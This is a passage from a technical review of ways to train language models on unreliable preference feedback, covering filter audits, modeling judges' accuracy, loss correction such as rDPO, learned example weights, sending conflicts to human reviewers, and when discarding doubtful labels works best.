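Auditors should decide which groups to compare, and how large a difference would matter, before they see the results. The clearest evidence against the bias would be that the filter keeps correct examples at nearly the same rate whether they are ordinary, hard, rare, unconventional or high-stakes. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in retention from 95% to 90%, an audit needs about 430 correct examples of each kind. These must come from the data before filtering, or from both the kept and the discarded examples with suitable weights.

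Even if the rates differ, the filter would be harmless if, over repeated runs, the filtered model did at least as well as the model trained on all the data on every kind of case, including the worst group, and produced as many different valid answers. If it did worse on hard cases, but a model trained on a random subset of the same size did just as badly, the likely cause would be the smaller amount of data rather than which examples the filter removed. If the random-subset model did better, but a model trained on a subset with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered data did as badly as the filtered model, the likely cause would be that mix. Repeating or reweighting the remaining hard examples might then be enough to fix the problem.

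## Using doubtful feedback instead of discarding it

A doubtful label usually carries some information, so a method that uses it could do better than one that discards it. But developers then need to know something like how accurate each judge is or how often the labels are wrong, and each method fails when that knowledge is missing or mistaken.

### Modeling each judge's accuracy

In 2024, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposed adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a judge's choice is expected to match their true preference. In a test where judges were likely to be unreliable, this adjustment led to preference models that gave factual accuracy more weight than those from existing methods did.

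Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe a common way to build accuracy into the model. It is the formula that Xu and colleagues use for flipped preferences, with the probability q that the judge reports the true preference in place of 1 − ε. If the true score of reply A is higher than that of reply B by Δ, the chance that the judge picks A is

qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ).

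With Δ = 2, a judge with q = 1 picks A 88% of the time, and a judge with q = 0.6 picks A 58% of the time. If the second judge picks B, the loss is 0.86, compared with 2.13 if the first judge does, and the choice has only about 6% as much influence on training.

Knowing each judge's accuracy can also save a label that an agreement filter would drop. Suppose two crowdworkers prefer reply A to a hard medical question and a doctor prefers reply B. If the crowdworkers are each 60% accurate on such questions, the doctor is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent, the odds in favor of B are 9/1.5², or 4 to 1. B therefore has an 80% chance of being the better reply, although a majority vote would choose A. On an easy question where all three are 90% accurate, the same votes would mean A has a 90% chance of being better.

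Developers can measure judges' accuracy by giving them questions with gold labels. Without gold labels, developers have to infer accuracy from how much the judges agree with each other, an approach that *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. The software estimates the right answers, scores each judge against those estimates, gives higher-scoring judges more influence over the next estimates, and repeats.

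Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, applied this idea to DPO. If p is the model's probability that a recorded choice is right and η is the annotator's estimated accuracy, the method's confidence in the label is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

Training pushes toward the recorded choice with weight w and toward the opposite choice with weight 1 − w. The method then re-estimates each annotator's accuracy as the average w of their labels. Using this method on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. The win rate also rose, by 3.3 and 7.0 points, on other datasets that don't record who gave each label, where the researchers treated all labels as coming from one annotator. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing labels with the model's own predictions,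 as filters do.

This comparison can remove almost all the influence of a correct but surprising label. Suppose a judge picks a reply that the model gives only a 1% chance of being the better one. If the judge's estimated accuracy is 90%, the label keeps about 7% of the influence it would have in ordinary DPO. At 99%, it keeps about 49%. The method therefore protects unusual answers only if it uses a very high accuracy estimate for the judge on that kind of question. But a judge who often prefers good, unusual replies will get a low estimate, because the model's low probabilities for those replies lower the average w. Cao, Xu and colleagues also warn that the method could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned.

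*REALM* (2026) shows that reliability can be hard to estimate without gold labels. Its method always ranked annotators in the right order. On tasks with several possible answers, it estimated the best annotator's reliability at between 0.81 and 0.99, when the true value was 0.9. But on one task with only two options, the usual number in preference comparisons, the estimate was 0.28.

Some methods that use doubtful feedback still discard part of it. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate how often each annotator picks A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. They then drop the pairs they estimate to be ties and give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. An evenly split pair still keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one, but dropping ties removes cases in which an unusual reply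 may be as good as a familiar one.

The method also assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every question. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) lets an annotator's error rate vary with the pair being compared. This is closer to the 2024 proposal, but it requires estimating more rates from the same data.

Hosseini and colleagues go further and reverse the labels of judges who are consistently wrong. When there are only two options, a judge who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time. Their method gives each judge a trust value, which is negative if the judge's choices should be reversed. In simulated control tasks where most judges were reliable, it learned better behavior than methods that treated all judges alike.

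Without that majority, the method can learn the reverse of the correct rewards and trust values, because both versions fit the data equally well. If most judges wrongly favor familiar answers, the few who correctly prefer unusual ones could get negative trust. Training would then reverse their correct labels, which is worse than dropping them.

*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modeling what judges believe. For example, a judge who wrongly thinks a program passed its tests may rate it highly. Although the rating is poor evidence about the program, it is good evidence that the judge values programs that work. Developers would need to know what the judge believed to infer this, and the paper analyzes when the judge's values remain ambiguous even with that knowledge.

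### Correcting for a known error rate

Loss correction needs only the error rate ε. Let ℓ(y) be the loss on the right choice and ℓ(y′) the loss on the wrong one. The aim is to find a corrected loss c whose average over random errors equals the loss on the right choice, whichever choice is right:

(1 − ε)c(y) + εc(y′) = ℓ(y)

(1 − ε)c(y′) + εc(y) = ℓ(y′)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

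c(y) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(y′)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the loss is 0.13 for the right choice and 2.13 for the wrong one, and 20% of labels are wrong. The corrected loss is −0.54 when the label is right and 2.79 when it is wrong. The average, 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, is 0.13, the same as the original loss with a correct label. The correction is therefore unbiased if errors are random and the error rate ε is accurate.

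Robust DPO (rDPO), a 2024 method, applies this correction to preference pairs. Unlike a filter, it doesn't reduce the influence of surprising labels. By Xu and colleagues' formulas, when ε is 10%, a label that the model gives a 1% probability has 113% of its ordinary influence. Under the reliability model, the same label had about 7% of its ordinary influence.

But the correction makes training noisier. When the error rate rises from 20% to 40%, the random variation in the corrected loss becomes about 3.7 times as large, so averaging it out takes about 13 times as many pairs. At 50%, the formula divides by zero. A large model can also push the corrected loss below zero without limit by memorizing the recorded labels, including the wrong ones.

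A single error rate also misleads when hard cases have more errors. If the true error rate is e but the correction assumes ε, the average corrected loss is

[(1 − e − ε)ℓ(y) + (e − ε)ℓ(y′)] / (1 − 2ε).

The thousand-example dataset had wrong labels on 5% of routine examples and 30% of hard ones, or 10% overall. A correction that assumes a 10% error rate for every example leaves the hard ones with an average loss of 0.75ℓ(y) + 0.25ℓ(y′), so it only reduces their effective error rate from 30% to 25%. It overcorrects the routine examples, which makes the model overconfident on them.

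Xu and colleagues tested this by flipping labels according to features of the replies, such as length. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, a small model trained with rDPO identified the better reply 47.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 70.8% for their own method, which estimates a separate error rate for each pair. The test favored their method because the flips came from the same kind of formula that it fits. When a judge model compared replies written by the trained models, their method led the best alternative by only 2.6 points.

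### Learning weights from a small clean set

The method that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2018 requires a small set of trusted examples instead of an error rate. At each training step, the software does the following:

1. It computes the parameter change that each training example in the batch would produce, and the change that would most reduce the loss on the clean set.
2. It gives an example more weight the more closely the two changes agree, and no weight if they conflict.
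3. It scales the weights to add up to one and updates the model.

This method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Unlike a filter based on loss, it can give more weight to a rare example with a high loss if learning from that example would improve results on the clean set.

A clean set without hard cases leaves the same gap in the weighted training data. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network uses completely separate parameters to recognize cars and ambulances. If the clean set contains only cars, training on ambulance examples can't improve performance on it, so the method gives those examples zero weight whether their labels are correct or not. If the clean set also included a few ambulances, the method would give positive weight to correct ambulance labels and none to incorrect ones. In a real network the parameters overlap, so with a clean set of only cars, an ambulance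 example's weight would depend on whether it helped the network recognize cars.

Ren and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the loss on the clean set never rises during training. The proof doesn't cover kinds of examples that the clean set lacks. These are likely to be the hard ones, because trusted labels are easiest to get for clear cases. *TASTE*, for instance, got reliable judgments partly by leaving out pairs of proposals with similar scores.

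### A 2026 test with random errors

In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) compared several of these approaches on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They randomly flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference labels in a summary dataset and a dialogue dataset. GPT-5.1 then compared each model's replies to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO.

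Their own method learns a weight for each pair without a clean set. A small network computes the weight from the scores of the two replies. The network is tuned so that the trained model will keep the same preference after the prompt has been translated into Chinese and back. This check uses only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident, so the method still filters by confidence.

The table shows wins minus losses against ordinary DPO, in percentage points. The margin of error is about five points either way.

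| | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogues, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correction (rDPO) | 32.9 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| Weight equal to the model's confidence in the label | 44.3 | 53.0 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 20.0 |
| Learned weights, no clean set | 47.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 44.9 | 60.8 | 24.0 |
| Learned weights, clean set | 41.4 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 22.9 |

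Every method beat ordinary DPO. Weighting by confidence, a gradual version of a loss filter, beat loss correction at 20% and 30% noise. But random errors are the kind that filters handle best. Qu and colleagues also don't report results for hard or unusual prompts, so the learned weights may have suppressed correct but surprising labels without lowering the average result.

The learned weights also became less informative as errors increased. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. For dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct pairs from flipped ones.

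The clean set gave no consistent advantage. Qu and colleagues suggest that it may not have represented the full range of preferences. They also proved that ideal weights can recover the result of training on clean labels, but only if every kind of pair has some chance of entering the clean set.

### Sending conflicts to people

When a model and its reward disagree, researchers can ask a person about the example instead of dropping it. CARE used a related idea when it acquired gold labels for a selected fifth of its problems. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a proxy reward, a reward model that only approximates what people want.

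Their software samples eight replies to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each reply's reward and its log-probability under the model are from their averages. The conflict score is the difference between these two numbers. If a reply's reward is one standard deviation above average and its log-probability is one below, the score is 2. People review the prompts that have high average scores and a poor match between the rankings of replies by reward and by log-probability. Their feedback improves the reward model, which is then used to train the language model.

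In the safety experiment, the language model and the reward model had learned about different categories of harm, with one in common. The table shows results with the strictest threshold for conflict. Lower safety scores and higher helpfulness scores are better.

| | Safety (harm score) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No added feedback | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Feedback on random examples | −0.64 | 1.03 |
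| Feedback on conflicts | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Choosing conflicts beat choosing the same number of random examples in all 12 comparisons, which covered two tasks, three thresholds and two sources of feedback. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues also say that stricter thresholds improved results despite leaving less feedback to use. But the random selections also improved as they got smaller, so the severity of the conflicts can't explain all of the gain.

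The "human" feedback came from GPT-4o or stronger reward models. Real people may be least reliable on these cases, as the researchers in *TASTE* were before they discussed their disagreements. The method also assumes that agreement between the model and the reward is mostly safe. If both favor the conventional answer and both are wrong, nobody will review the case.

People can also repair examples instead of judging them. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small models and people working under time limits to simulate unreliable example answers and comparisons. They favor improving the example answers over further training on the unreliable comparisons.

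### Keeping low-quality text in pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the web. Developers usually filter this text heavily. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that with a large enough model and enough training, it was better not to filter at all.

They took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and applied five standard filters. The loosest kept 50% of the text and the strictest 2%. They trained models of various sizes on each version, often with many passes through the data, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filters gave better results than no filter. Among models with 330 million parameters or more, those trained on the unfiltered text eventually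 reached a lower loss than those trained on any filtered version.

When the researchers added web pages with their words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most amounts of this text than without it. The scrambled pages still contained information about which words occur together.

Filtering remains useful when computation is limited. The researchers project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on data selected by one standard filter only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens.

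The result doesn't carry over directly to wrong labels or preferences. Spam is low-quality text, but it correctly shows what spam looks like, and a large model can learn to predict it without writing that way elsewhere. A wrong label teaches the model the wrong answer to a question it needs to get right. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model the wrong capital. In four subjects they checked, web pages that supported the right answer to a test question were at least 12 times as common as pages that contradicted it, and few sources of doubtful feedback are likely to be that accurate.

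A model trained with the scrambled pages lost its advantage when predicting the first word of a page, where nothing yet shows whether the page is scrambled. Wrong preference labels often have no visible sign that they are wrong, either. A record of who gave each label can provide that sign, which is why reliability models use it.

### When dropping is the better choice

Discarding feedback is often best when its errors are systematic or malicious, because most alternatives assume that errors are independent or that most judges are reliable. Software that estimates accuracy from agreement can rate ten fake accounts as highly accurate if they always agree with one another. If investigators find that the accounts are fake, removing all their labels is safer than estimating a weight for them.

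Average accuracy can also hide a targeted attack. Suppose 5% of posts on a social network contain hate speech. A malicious annotator could label all of those as acceptable, judge every other post correctly, and still be 95% accurate. Giving the annotator's labels a high weight would teach the model to accept hate speech, while reversing them all would ruin the correct ones. Once developers discover the pattern, they can drop the annotator's labels and have someone else judge the posts.

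Systematic mistakes can be accidental. A grading program might mark long correct answers as wrong, for example, and such errors don't cancel out. Repairing the program is best. Until then, discarding all its grades for long answers would do less harm than training on them, though the model would get less practice with long answers.

Dropping doubtful labels also loses little when better labels exist for the same kind of case. By a standard measure, a 90% accurate choice between two options carries about as much information as 18 independent choices that are 60% accurate. Developers with plenty of the better labels can drop the others and avoid estimating their accuracy. But if the 60% labels are the only ones for a rare disease, dropping them removes everything the data contains about how to recognize that disease.
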